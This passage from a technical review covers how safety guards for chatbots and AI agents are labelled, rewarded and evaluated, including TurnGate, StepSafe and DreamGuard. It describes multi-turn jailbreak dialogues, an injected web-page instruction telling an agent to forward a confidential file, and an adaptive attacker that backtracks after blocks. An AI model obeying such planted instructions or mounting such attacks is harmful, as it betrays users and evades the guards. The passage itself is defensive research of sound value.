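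Shen and colleagues set $t^*=\infty$ for every benign dialogue because its goal is harmless, and they describe the second-model check only for harmful dialogues. If the assistant eventually gave dangerous help in a benign dialogue, the dialogue would therefore keep its benign label. The last reply in the trafficking example explains how predictable migration flows spread enforcement thin, which might interest smugglers as well as sociologists.

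MTID matches the vocabulary of the two kinds of dialogue, but the conversations can differ from the first message. StepGen, the data generator behind *StepGuard*, matches its safe and unsafe examples more closely. It picks a type of risk and a set of tools, then plans a task for an agent in which the first unsafe action is called the anchor. It discards any plan without a unique anchor. After simulating the plan, StepGen keeps everything before the anchor and regenerates the rest twice. In one continuation the agent declines the risky action, and in the other it recognises the risk and completes the task safely. StepGen also generates an ordinary task with the same tools, so that the guard cannot treat a tool's name as a sign of danger.

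Suppose an agent reads a supplier's web page that contains a planted instruction to forward a confidential file. In the unsafe continuation, the agent forwards the file. In the two safe ones, it refuses or carries on with the original task. The planted instruction is in the prefix of all three, so a guard has to base its label on what the agent does next. If it reacts to the instruction alone, it will wrongly flag both safe continuations.

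StepGen's labels come from the script, so no one has to search a finished record for the unsafe step. This assumes that the simulated agent followed the script and did nothing unsafe before the anchor. A rule-based program checks the format of each trajectory and where the tools' inputs came from, while a model checks that the anchor is correct and the scenario realistic. StepGen drops the whole group if it fails either check. These checks can catch a badly executed plan, but they can't show that simulated violations resemble real ones.

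Gu and colleagues used a similar method for part of StepSafe's training data. They generated 512 unsafe trajectories, each with a benign twin. The two are identical up to the violation and then differ in one respect, such as a permission or a recipient. The right answer is Continue at every step they share.

### Marking a window in a finished record

Scripted labels are available only for scripted trajectories. For existing records of agents, Gu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read each trajectory to the end and mark three of the agent's actions when the trajectory was unsafe:

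- the signal $s$, the first action at which the risk is visible in the prefix;
- the boundary $b$, the action that violates the policy;
- the last preventable step $h$, the latest point at which an intervention still prevents the harm.

It is always true that $s\le b\le h$, and two or all three can fall on the same action. The right decision is Continue before $s$, Ask from $s$ until just before $b$, and Stop from $b$ to $h$. Training excludes steps after $h$.

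*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Suppose the agent then emails the link to an outsider, and the policy forbids public links. Creating the link is the boundary, and sending the email is probably the last preventable step. Moving the file might be the signal, but agents move files into folders all the time, so whether it counts as one depends on how much evidence the labeller requires.

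Gu and colleagues concede that the start of the window, $s$, is subjective, so they measure the timing of interventions against $h$, which the irreversible action determines. Their training still depends on $s$, because the right decision changes there from Continue to Ask. Of the 2,402 examples in the initial fine-tuning, 286 are labelled Ask and 194 are labelled Stop, so more than half of the intervention labels are in the part of the window whose start is hardest to place. The benign twins avoid this difficulty, because their shared steps are all labelled Continue and the signal can't come before the boundary.

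Lin and colleagues mark only the first hazard step, which is the earliest proposed action that would cause a concrete hazardous outcome if the agent carried it out. In their example this is the creation of the link. DreamGuard learns from labels without reinforcement learning, but a per-step reward could use the same labels. Three rules govern the choice of step:

- The hazard must be concrete. An action that merely looks sensitive does not count.
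- The step must be the earliest one that crosses the safety boundary by itself.
- If the record does not show clearly which step that is, the trajectory keeps its overall label but is left out of the timing metrics.

The third rule makes the timing results more reliable, though it also removes the cases in which a guard would find timing hardest.

DreamGuard's training also uses a graded risk target for the three steps before the hazard. For a step $d$ steps before it, the target is

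$$y=\exp\left(-\frac{d-1}{1.5}\right)$$

which gives 1 for the step just before the hazard, 0.51 for the one before that and 0.26 for the earliest. The target depends only on distance, so moving a file counts as fully risky if the public link comes next. If another agent moved the same file and then finished its work properly, the same move would have a target of 0.

Researchers disagree about what timely intervention means. Lin and colleagues report the share of unsafe trajectories in which a guard intervenes before the hazard step, and treat a higher share as better. Gu and colleagues consider an intervention early if it comes two or more actions before the last preventable step, and argue that early alarms can stop benign work. A developer has to decide first how much a lost step of legitimate work matters compared with the chance of a missed harm, because the labels don't determine this.

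### How far labellers agree

Lin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether people agree on the step at which intervention becomes right. They used four sets of agent trajectories. One, SafetyDrift, already had labels for each step, which they audited and kept. For the other three, GPT-5.1 proposed labels, two people reviewed them independently, and Lin and colleagues adjudicated the disagreements.

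| Set of trajectories | Agreement on the exact step | Agreement within one step | Changed in adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 100.0% | 1.9% |
| AgentDojo | 88.1% | 95.1% | 4.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | 84.9% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| ASSE-Security | 79.6% | 89.6% | 8.9% |

On ASSE-Security, the reviewers disagreed about the exact step in one in five cases, and in about half of those they were more than one step apart. The true disagreement rate may be higher, because both reviewers started from the same model's proposals. Lin and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.84 on every set, but it measures agreement only on whether a trajectory contains a hazard step, not on which step it is.

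DreamGuard was trained only on SafetyDrift, so the noisier labels affected its test results but not its training. It intervened before the hazard step in 34.8% of unsafe ASSE-Security trajectories. This figure depends on where the labels are placed, because moving a label one step later would make an intervention at the hazard step count as one before it.

To validate StepSafe's labels, Gu and colleagues use a second model to check each proposed label against the prefix, without access to the first model's reasoning or the benchmark's verdict on the trajectory. This model looks for typical mistakes, such as treating a refusal as a violation or assuming that an agent may use a tool just because it is available. Gu and colleagues set aside steps without a defensible label. They report no agreement figures for human labellers.

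They also tested their labels for the last preventable step indirectly. If the labels came too early, monitors that intervened correctly would appear late, so they compared how often each of 14 monitors flagged an unsafe trajectory at any point with how often it did so in time. The two rates differed by at most 2.3 percentage points for 12 of the monitors. The large exception was Qwen3Guard, a guard for general content, which flagged 43.7% of unsafe trajectories but only 24.4% in time.

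This is good evidence that few of the labels are much too early. It would not reveal labels that are too late, because a late label makes more interventions count as timely and brings the two rates closer together. It also does not test the signal or the boundary, which determine most of the training labels.

Shen and colleagues report no agreement figure for MTID, either between people or between the two models. They resolved the inconsistencies that the second model found but do not state how many there were. They cite earlier evidence that different judge models grade such attacks consistently, but it is easier to agree on whether an attack succeeded than on the turn at which it succeeded.

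Mislabelling the closure turn by one turn can reverse the sign of a reward. With the invented rewards from the earlier payroll conversation, passing turn 3 earns +1 if the closure turn is labelled 4 and −3 if it is labelled 3. Per-turn rewards are least reliable near the closure turn, where training the guard to distinguish Pass from Block matters most. TrajSafe's reward avoids this error because it uses only the goal's label, though the classifier that scores harm can also make mistakes.

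### What the labeller knows and the guard does not

Unlike TurnGate, MTID's judge sees the user's goal. In principle this is an advantage, since a judge with no more information than the guard would make mistakes on the same conversations. The extra information is a problem only when nothing in the prefix reveals the goal. Sometimes the text does reveal it, as in an MTID dialogue where the user asks two questions about securing cryptocurrency transactions and then asks how to build the same mechanisms into a phishing site. Any careful reader of the third message could agree with the label.

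When the text does not reveal whether the user means harm, as with the fraudster and the personnel officer, the guard can learn only which kind of user is more common in its training data. Suppose a prefix turns up nine times as often in harmful dialogues as in benign ones. In MTID, where the two kinds are equally common, nine out of ten dialogues with that prefix would be harmful. If only one real conversation in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of real conversations with that prefix would be. A guard trained on the labels as they stand could then block far too often, even though the labels were correct.

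Lin and colleagues' reviewers had the different advantage of seeing the consequences of each action. StepSafe's labeller also read to the end of the trajectory, but later checks limit the effect of hindsight. A second model sees only the prefix, and automatic checks require any quoted evidence to appear in the prefix and reject any reference to later events. Hindsight affects StepGen least, because its matched continuations differ in the proposed action, which the guard can read.

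### Where the recorded dialogues stop

MTID's harmful dialogues end at the closure turn, $t^*$, while its benign ones continue until the user has a full answer. The guard cannot see that a dialogue is about to end, so the cutoff does not directly reveal the label. But no training example shows a harmful conversation after $t^*$, so the data do not teach a guard what to do once it has missed that turn. In the payroll conversation, a late block might still prevent the fraudster from getting a better email.

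Shen and colleagues also discarded dialogues of fewer than two turns. Since harmful dialogues end at $t^*$, the closure turn is never turn 1, and Pass is always the right answer at turn 1. A guard could learn that first messages are always safe, but in ordinary traffic some are harmful. If benign dialogues also tend to be longer than harmful ones, a high turn number suggests that the user is harmless. Continuing some harmful dialogues past $t^*$ and adding some that close at turn 1 would reduce both problems.

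Benign dialogues have to end with a complete answer. Otherwise, the guard could learn to block any detailed, thorough draft.

### What the labels cost

Labelling a whole conversation can take almost no work. TrajSafe's scenarios were already sorted into malicious and benign, so nobody had to read the conversations to label them.

Labelling each turn costs more, but usually much less than the number of turns suggests. One closure turn labels an entire MTID dialogue, and the simulated user needed the sufficiency test anyway to know when to stop. The main additional expense was the second-model check. At two tests per harmful dialogue, that is about 16,000 model calls for the whole dataset. StepSafe's reinforcement learning data contain 22,000 labelled steps in 3,184 trajectories, or about seven per trajectory, and three landmarks are enough to determine the right decision at each of them. (Gu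 and colleagues also label the type of violation and the evidence for it, which takes more work.)

Recorded conversations with real users are harder to label. If the user's goal is known, an annotator can find the closure turn by binary search, because sufficiency never reverses. In an eight-turn dialogue that certainly ends in harm, this takes three tests, starting with turn 4. But the goal is often unknown, and then an annotator has to read the conversation and guess even to label it as a whole. Real violations are also rare, and *StepGuard* cites this and the expense of writing examples by hand as its reasons for generating data. Kuo and colleagues annotated 2,177 dialogues by hand, so human labelling is feasible at that scale, but MTID has more than seven times as many.

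## Rewarding a block at the right turn

Once every harmful dialogue has a marked closure turn, a developer can reward a guard for both whether and when it blocks. Shen and colleagues used this approach to train TurnGate on MTID, first with weighted labels and then by reinforcement learning with a reward at every turn.

### Choosing when to stop

In a stopping problem, someone watches a process and decides at each moment whether to end it or let it continue. TurnGate's task has this form because the guard has only two actions and a Block ends the dialogue. Write $\eta_\pi$ for the turn at which a guard $\pi$ first blocks, with $\eta_\pi=\infty$ if it never does. The value $U$ of a run depends only on how $\eta_\pi$ compares with the closure turn $t^*$:

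$$U=\begin{cases}-c_{\mathrm{early}}(1-\phi) & \eta_\pi<t^*<\infty\\ u_{\mathrm{hit}} & \eta_\pi=t^*<\infty\\ -c_{\mathrm{miss}} & t^*<\eta_\pi\\ -c_{\mathrm{fp}} & \eta_\pi<t^*=\infty\\ u_{\mathrm{ben}} & \eta_\pi=t^*=\infty\end{cases}$$

The five cases are, in order, an early block, a block exactly at $t^*$, a miss, a false positive and a benign dialogue that runs to its end. The $u$ terms are gains and the $c$ terms are penalties. The function $\phi$, between 0 and 1, gives partial credit for an early block, so a block just before closure can score higher than one at the start. The guard's objective, $J(\pi)$, is the average of $U$ over all dialogues.

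### The reward for each decision

The objective scores a finished run. For training, Shen and colleagues turn it into a reward for each decision:

| Situation at turn $t$ | Pass | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful dialogue, before $t^*$ | $+u_{\mathrm{ben}}$ | $-c_{\mathrm{early}}(1-\phi)$ |
| Harmful dialogue, at $t^*$ | $-c_{\mathrm{miss}}$ | $+u_{\mathrm{hit}}$ |
| Benign dialogue, any turn | $+u_{\mathrm{ben}}$ | $-c_{\mathrm{fp}}$ |

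(Taken literally, their formula also adds the early-block cost to a Block in a benign dialogue, since every turn comes before $t^*=\infty$. The table follows the objective, which has only $c_{\mathrm{fp}}$ in that case.)

These rewards do not add up to $J$. The objective gives $u_{\mathrm{ben}}$ once for a whole benign dialogue and nothing for the harmless opening of a harmful one, while the per-turn version gives it for every correct Pass in either kind. A ten-turn benign dialogue is then worth $10u_{\mathrm{ben}}$, and the guard earns more reward by letting an attacker talk until just before closure. Counting an attacker's harmless turns as a benefit is odd. The best defence is that the guard usually can't tell yet that the user is an attacker, and a legitimate user would have wanted those turns.

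Runs A, B and C from the earlier four-turn example show the effect. The closure turn is turn 4. Set every coefficient to 1, give no credit for early blocks, and leave out discounting and normalisation:

| Run | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Return from turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blocks at turn 4) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 |
| B (never blocks) | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| C (blocks at turn 2) | +1 | −1 | – | – | 0 |

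Outcome-only reward gave B and C the same score. Here B does better than C, although B let the harm through and C prevented it, because B collected two more rewards for passing. A developer who wants the miss to score worse has to set $c_{\mathrm{miss}}$ above 3. In general, a miss scores below a block at turn $k$ only if

$$c_{\mathrm{miss}}>(t^*-k)\,u_{\mathrm{ben}}+c_{\mathrm{early}}(1-\phi)$$

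so the necessary penalty grows with the length of the dialogue.

Adding up later rewards also brings back some of the noise of a shared score. All three runs passed turn 1 on identical text, but the returns for that decision are 4, 2 and 0.

### When a block pays

Shen and colleagues do not derive a rule for when a guard should block, but one follows from their rewards. Let $p$ be the probability, given the prefix, that the current turn is the closure turn. Let $c$ be the cost of a wrong block, which is $c_{\mathrm{fp}}$ in a benign dialogue, $c_{\mathrm{early}}(1-\phi)$ in a harmful one, and an average of the two if the guard can't tell which it is in. Let $V$ be the return that the guard can expect from later turns if it passes and the dialogue continues. Blocking has the higher expected return if

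$$p\,u_{\mathrm{hit}}-(1-p)\,c\;>\;-p\,c_{\mathrm{miss}}+(1-p)(u_{\mathrm{ben}}+V)$$

which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{u_{\mathrm{ben}}+V+c}{u_{\mathrm{ben}}+V+c+u_{\mathrm{hit}}+c_{\mathrm{miss}}}$$

With every coefficient at 1, the threshold is 0.50 when the guard can expect nothing from later turns ($V=0$) and 0.71 when it can expect three more correct passes ($V=3$). The guard should therefore need stronger evidence to block early in a promising conversation than at the end of one. $V$ also depends on the guard's skill. A guard that tends to miss closures can expect less from later turns and should block sooner.

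An early block can be the right choice under this rule. Suppose the guard assigns probability 1 to the user being an attacker, and 0.50 each to closure at turn 3 and closure at turn 4. If it passes turn 3 and the dialogue hasn't closed, it will block at turn 4, so $V=1$. The threshold at turn 3 is 0.60 and $p$ is 0.50, so the guard should wait. If $c_{\mathrm{miss}}$ is 3 instead of 1, the threshold falls to 0.43 and the guard should block at turn 3, even though half of those blocks will be one turn early.

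Discounting also makes early blocks more attractive. If each turn counts half as much as the one before it, three future passes are worth 0.875 instead of 3, and the threshold drops from 0.71 to 0.59.

### Weighted labels

TurnGate starts from Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. It reads the prefix and outputs one digit, 0 for Block or 1 for Pass, with no written reasoning. Each decision is therefore a single token, which receives all the credit for that turn. Shen and colleagues chose a small model partly because the guard has to run before every reply. They tried models of up to 16 billion parameters and saw no significant advantage, but they describe that exploration as shallow.

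The first stage is supervised. Each dialogue becomes a set of separate examples, one per turn, with the correct answer $y_t$ derived from $t^*$. Training minimises a weighted loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\sum_t w_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x_t),\qquad w_t\propto|R_t|$$

The weights matter because a harmful dialogue contains exactly one Block label and a benign dialogue contains none. If both kinds averaged four turns, only one label in eight would be Block, and a guard could match most labels by passing everything. If $u_{\mathrm{hit}}$ is 5 and $u_{\mathrm{ben}}$ is 1, each Block label counts as much as five Pass labels.

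Reward magnitudes affect the guard before reinforcement learning begins. If all the coefficients were equal, and each weight came from the reward for the correct answer, this earlier stage would be the same as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The two methods produced very different guards, which suggests that Shen and colleagues gave a correct Block more weight than a correct Pass.

### Credit without a value model

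In the second stage, Shen and colleagues normalise the rewards within each group of examples, which gives $\hat R_t$, and then work backwards from the last turn $T$:

$$\hat A_t=\hat R_t+\gamma\lambda\hat A_{t+1},\qquad \hat A_{T+1}=0$$

Written out, the advantage is $\hat R_t+\gamma\lambda\hat R_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\hat R_{t+2}+\dots$, a discounted sum of the normalised rewards from turn $t$ onwards. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TurnGate*, their project page, call this generalized advantage estimation. In its usual form, that method relies on a value model, like the second model that PPO trains, and replaces $\hat R_t$ in the recursion with

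$$\delta_t=R_t+\gamma V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)$$

which measures whether a turn went better than the value model predicted. There $\lambda$ controls how far training trusts those predictions. TurnGate learns no value model, so $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ have no separate roles. Only their product matters, and it acts as a single discount factor.

Without a value model, the only baseline is the group average used in normalisation, which does not account for how hard each prefix is unless the group contains only similar prefixes. Shen and colleagues normalise "within each prompt group" but do not specify whether a group covers one dialogue, all 20 dialogues for the same goal, or something else.

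TurnGate normalises each reward before adding later ones. Because dialogues differ in length according to when the guard blocks, this order also changes the relative weight of future passes, an effect the paper does not discuss. Suppose the group consists of runs A, B and C, and normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, as in GRPO. The ten rewards are eight of +1 and two of −1, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so each +1 becomes +0.5 and each −1 becomes −2. The reward for a correct future pass was equal in size to the penalty for a mistake, and is now a quarter of it. By the threshold rule, a guard with three correct passes ahead of it should now block at a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.71. If TurnGate's training worked like this, it favoured blocking earlier than the stated coefficients imply.

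### Training on stored dialogues

The guard learned from stored dialogues. Training therefore takes little compute, since nobody has to simulate a user, and the closure-turn labels stay valid. If a decision could change what the user wrote next, someone would have to find $t^*$ again in each new conversation. But the guard is not trained against an attacker who reacts to being blocked.

Shen and colleagues do not say how they produced the Pass and Block decisions attached to these dialogues, or what values they gave the reward coefficients, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. The public code, Graph-COM's *TurnGate*, has its settings in separate scripts for the two training stages. Its introduction does not list the values, so the settings behind the published results remain unclear here.

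The origin of the decisions matters. If they were simply the correct answers, every reward would be positive before normalisation and the second stage would resemble another round of weighted supervised training. If the supervised checkpoint sampled them, they would include mistakes to learn from. The training objective points to sampling:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon')\hat A_t\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid x_t)}$$

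A ratio like $\rho_t$ normally corrects for the difference between the current policy and the one that chose the actions. Here the policy in the denominator is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, presumably the supervised checkpoint.

GRPO's clipping compares the policy with a recent copy of itself, so many small steps can add up to a large change. If TurnGate's reference stays fixed, clipping limits the total change instead. For example, if the clipping limits are 0.8 and 1.2 and the checkpoint gives Pass a probability of 0.7 at a closure turn, penalizing that Pass stops improving the objective once its probability falls to 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7). TurnGate would still pass, because it always outputs the likelier answer. Reinforcement learning would then mostly change decisions on which the checkpoint was nearly undecided, although training on one example also shifts the guard's answers to others.

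### Results against each control

Shen and colleagues trained three controls from the same base model. The conversation-level control learned from one label per dialogue, without $t^*$. The plain turn-level control learned from equally weighted per-turn labels. The weighted control is the supervised checkpoint that TurnGate's reinforcement learning started from.

| Guard | Benign dialogues passed | Missed | Blocked early | Blocked at $t^*$ | F1, linear credit |
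|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation-level labels | 60.9% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 0.568 |
| Turn labels, equal weights | 93.0% | 73.8% | 9.8% | 16.3% | 0.361 |
| Turn labels, weighted | 84.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% | 0.610 |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 0.699 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the benign pass rate and a harmful-side score, which gives 1 for a block at $t^*$, $\eta_\pi/t^*$ for an early block and 0 for a miss. A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so a monitor can't get a high F1 by blocking nearly everything. One untrained monitor, a prompted 120-billion-parameter model, passed only 2.3% of the benign dialogues. Its harmful-side score was 0.574, higher than the weighted control's 0.479, but its F1 was 0.045. The best untrained monitor by F1, a prompted GPT-5.2 that read only the user's messages, reached 0.516.

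The conversation-level control missed few attacks but blocked 39% of benign dialogues, and most of its blocks on harmful dialogues came too early. A guard that learned which dialogues are harmful, but not when they become harmful, would likely behave this way.

Plain turn-level training had a lower F1 than this control and missed nearly three-quarters of the attacks, although Shen and colleagues write that the control did worse than the turn-level methods across the board. Turn labels alone mostly taught the guard to pass. Weighting them raised F1 by 0.249, and reinforcement learning added another 0.089. On these figures, most of the gain came from the weights, which a developer can use without reinforcement learning.

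TurnGate missed about 212 of the 1,200 harmful test dialogues, compared with about 455 for the weighted control. The dialogues come from only 60 goals, but the drop is still about two and a half standard errors if the 20 dialogues for each goal are counted as one observation and the two guards' results are treated as independent. By the same cautious calculation, the rise in exact blocks is less than one standard error. The evidence is fairly strong that TurnGate misses fewer harmful dialogues than its supervised checkpoint on this kind of data, but weaker that it is better at finding the exact turn.

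That calculation accounts only for the choice of test goals. Shen and colleagues trained each guard with one random seed, 42, so the results do not show how much the numbers would vary between training runs.

None of the controls used reinforcement learning with outcome reward alone. The conversation-level control differs from TurnGate in its labels, weighting and training method, so its poor result is weak evidence about outcome-only reward. A fair test would start from the weighted checkpoint, use the same dialogues and decisions, and give every decision in a run the same total score. Shen and colleagues also don't report results for a guard that only continued weighted supervised training. That comparison would have shown whether TurnGate improved because of its rewards or just because of more training.

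### The rise in early blocks

Reinforcement learning produced a net reduction of about 242 misses. Exact blocks rose by about 85 and early blocks by about 157, so roughly two-thirds of the reduction came from blocking too soon. The average distance between the block and the closure turn also grew, from 0.90 turns to 1.02. If that average excludes missed dialogues, as the figures imply, early blocks came about two turns before closure both before and after reinforcement learning, but TurnGate made more of them afterward.

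More early blocks would normally mean more false positives, yet the benign pass rate hardly changed. Most likely, TurnGate became better at recognising harmful dialogues before they closed. MTID's harmful and benign conversations can differ from the first message onward, so a guard can often find evidence of a harmful goal long before closure. An operator may welcome these early blocks, since an attacker has little claim to two more harmless turns. The result is less reassuring for cases like the payroll conversation, whose opening messages contain no such evidence.

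Partial credit in model selection may have added to the trend. Shen and colleagues saved several checkpoints during training and chose among them by F1 on the validation dialogues, with linear credit for early blocks. A block at turn 2 of a dialogue that ends at turn 4 earns 2/4, or 0.5. A stricter version squares the fraction to give 0.25, and the strictest gives no credit for early blocks.

Two hypothetical checkpoints have the same benign pass rate. The first blocks 45% of harmful dialogues at $t^*$, blocks 20% early and misses 35%. The second blocks 40% at $t^*$, blocks 45% early and misses 15%. In the test, TurnGate's early blocks received an average credit of about 0.46. At that rate, the harmful-side scores are 0.54 and 0.61, so selection picks the second checkpoint. With no credit for early blocks, it would pick the first. Each exact block that becomes an early block lowers the total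 by 0.54, and each miss that becomes an early block raises it by 0.46. A checkpoint that turns 100 exact blocks into early ones therefore scores higher if it also turns about 118 misses into early blocks.

Some credit for early blocks is reasonable, because under a rule without it, stopping an attack one turn early scores no better than letting it succeed. Selection can't explain the whole difference, because Shen and colleagues chose the controls by the same rule, and TurnGate still beats the weighted control when early blocks earn nothing (F1 of 0.553 against 0.487). But the published results don't separate the effect of selection from that of the training reward.

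A simple experiment could test whether reinforcement learning did more than make the guard more likely to block. Both guards give a probability for Block, and the tests use only the more likely answer, which is equivalent to a cut-off of 0.5. Researchers could lower the weighted control's cut-off until it missed 17.7% of attacks, then count the benign dialogues it blocked. Graph-COM lists a trained model, TurnGate-0.1, for download, so outside researchers could run at least TurnGate's half of the comparison.

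### New subjects

Shen and colleagues also trained guards on only one of MTID's two fields and tested them on both. "Weighted" in this table means the supervised checkpoint.

| Trained on | Tested on | Guard | Benign passed | Missed | Early | At $t^*$ | F1, linear credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Chemistry | Weighted | 98.4% | 21.4% | 37.2% | 41.4% | 0.745 |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | TurnGate | 97.4% | 11.8% | 46.3% | 42.0% | 0.795 |
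| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Weighted | 97.0% | 33.4% | 30.0% | 36.6% | 0.671 |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | TurnGate | 92.9% | 20.8% | 39.3% | 39.9% | 0.745 |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Weighted | 93.1% | 72.1% | 12.5% | 15.3% | 0.352 |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | TurnGate | 86.3% | 50.3% | 22.8% | 26.9% | 0.543 |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | Weighted | 86.7% | 67.5% | 15.7% | 16.7% | 0.390 |
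| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | TurnGate | 73.9% | 41.2% | 26.0% | 32.8% | 0.578 |

Reinforcement learning helped most in the unfamiliar field, where it raised F1 by about 0.19 in both directions. It increased exact blocks there at least as much as early ones, but the benign pass rate also fell more, by 7 points in one direction and 13 in the other. Compared with guards trained on the field in question, TurnGate missed more than twice the share of attacks when it moved to cybersecurity and more than three times the share when it moved to chemistry, though Shen and colleagues call the loss from changing fields moderate.

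In chemistry, the familiar field, nearly all the improvement came from early blocks, which rose by 9.1 points, while exact blocks rose by 0.6.

The single-field guards blocked 2.6% and 7.1% of benign dialogues in their own fields, while the TurnGate trained on both fields blocked 16.6% of the combined set. Its training data covered both fields, so it should have done about as well. The two fields may interfere with each other in training, or results may vary this much between training runs. The gap is many times larger than the 0.6-point change in benign pass rate between the weighted control and TurnGate, so that change is weak evidence that reinforcement learning left benign users unaffected.

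### Attackers who adapt

In tests on stored dialogues, a block ends the attack. In a second set of tests, Shen and colleagues ran the attack program behind MTID's harmful dialogues live against an assistant protected by TurnGate. The program keeps a tree of conversation states. After a block or an unhelpful reply, it returns to an earlier point and tries another line of questions, using notes on what failed. It had one, three or five rounds per goal, with five attempts in each round.

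With one round, the attacker succeeded on 26% of goals. With five rounds, it succeeded on just under 68%, compared with about 77% against a monitor prompted to infer the user's intention. So TurnGate slows a persistent attacker more than it stops one. This is unsurprising, because its reward assumes that a Block ends the conversation, while this attacker uses a Block to decide where to try next. A deployed guard could track earlier blocks on the same account, but TurnGate's training does not cover this.

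At five rounds, TurnGate also lowered attack success in 10 of 12 categories from three other collections of harmful requests. Shen and colleagues reported the largest reductions for illegal goods (up to 45%) and physical harm (up to 40%). TurnGate did not lower attack success for malware and hacking in one collection, even though it had trained on cybersecurity. It still helped when Gemini-3.1-Pro replaced the assistant used in training, and it helped less against a different attack program.

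For the live tests, Shen and colleagues report only how often attacks succeed, so a guard that blocked everything would score perfectly. They describe comparisons with untrained monitors, existing guards and no defence, but not with the weighted checkpoint, so the live results can't be attributed to the reinforcement learning stage.

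## Comparing decisions made at the same point

TurnGate's training carries later rewards back to earlier turns. Gu and colleagues instead trained StepSafe with a method they call stage-aligned policy optimization (SAPO), which credits each verdict only for the step it concerns, and only by comparison with other verdicts on the same prefix.

### Replaying a recorded trajectory

StepSafe learns from recorded agent trajectories and writes a short explanation with each verdict. A verdict of Continue moves the replay to the next recorded action, while Ask or Stop ends it. Training replays each trajectory eight times, which gives up to eight verdicts on exactly the same text at each action.

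Gu and colleagues object to two existing ways of scoring these replays. One of them, trajectory-level GRPO, gives the whole replay a single score, so a correct Continue at step 1 loses credit if the guard misses a violation at step 7. The guard's verdicts don't change the recorded actions, and the guard doesn't see its own earlier verdicts, so the later miss has no bearing on whether the earlier Continue was correct. These errors in credit mostly average out, as they did in the four runs of the harmful dialogue, so the objection is mainly that this scoring adds noise.

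Step-level GRPO scores every verdict separately but normalises the scores over all the verdicts on a task, so the credit for a correct decision depends on how many mistakes the guard made elsewhere. In the four runs, turn 4 is the closure turn. Run A blocks there, B and D never block, and C blocks at turn 2. Eleven of the 14 decisions are correct. If a correct decision scores +1 and a wrong one −1, normalisation changes these scores to +0.52 and −1.91. The four passes at turn 1 each receive +0.52, although no run tried anything else there. If B and D had also blocked at turn 4, those passes would have received +0.28 each.

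Routine steps also outnumber the steps that need intervention. Only three of the 14 decisions in the example concern turn 4, and about 85% of the labelled steps in StepSafe's data are marked Continue. If every decision counts equally, most of the training goes into steps that the guard usually gets right.

*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026), a paper on training agents without a verifier, normalises rewards over all the turns of all the runs for a query, then passes them back as discounted returns. An argument for this pooling is that normalising each turn separately would rescale every turn to the same variance, so a turn where little was at stake would count as much as one where a lot was. SAPO compares decisions within one prefix but avoids this problem by not rescaling the scores.

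### A score for each stage

The score $\sigma$ of a verdict depends on where the step falls relative to the three labelled landmarks: the signal $s$, the boundary $b$ and the last preventable step $h$.

| Stage | Condition | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | safe trajectory, or $t<s$ | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Clarification | $s\le t<b$ | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Boundary | $t=b<h$ | −1 | 0 | +1 |
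| After the boundary | $b<t<h$ | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last preventable step | $t=h$ | −1 | −1 | +1 |

(The main text of the paper gives a malformed verdict −1, while its appendix describes a penalty of 0.1.)

Asking a question is the best response while an answer could still prevent the harm, but it becomes less valuable as the harm gets closer. At the last step where the harm can be prevented, asking scores as badly as allowing the action.

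The scores also determine the guard's best action when the stage is uncertain. Suppose something is clearly wrong, but it is unclear whether the current action crosses the boundary, and the guard will have further chances to intervene. If $c$ is the probability that the step is still in the clarification stage, Ask has an expected score of $c$ and Stop has $1-0.5c$. Ask is better only when $c$ is above 2/3, so the scores favour Stop in doubtful cases.

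### The comparison at one prefix

Suppose $n$ responses share a prefix and have the scores $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$. The advantage of response $i$ is its score minus the average score of the others:

$$A_i=\sigma_i-\frac{(\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_n)-\sigma_i}{n-1}$$

A leave-one-out baseline compares each response's score with the mean score of the other replays that reach the same prefix. If only one replay reaches the prefix, its advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the advantage equals $n/(n-1)$ times the difference between the response's score and the mean of the whole group, where $n$ is the group size. GRPO includes the response in its own baseline, which slightly shrinks the advantage.

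This applies to the four runs if turn 4 counts as the signal, the boundary and the last preventable step. A Pass then corresponds to Continue and a Block to Stop.

| Turn | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass, 0 | Pass, 0 | Pass, 0 | Pass, 0 |
| 2 | Pass, +0.67 | Pass, +0.67 | Block, −2 | Pass, +0.67 |
| 3 | Pass, 0 | Pass, 0 | – | Pass, 0 |
| 4 | Block, +2 | Pass, −1 | – | Pass, −1 |

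At turn 2, each pass scores +1, while the other three responses average 1/3. The block scores −1, while the other three average +1. At turn 4, run A's block scores +1, while the other responses average −1. Each pass at that turn scores −1, while the others average 0.

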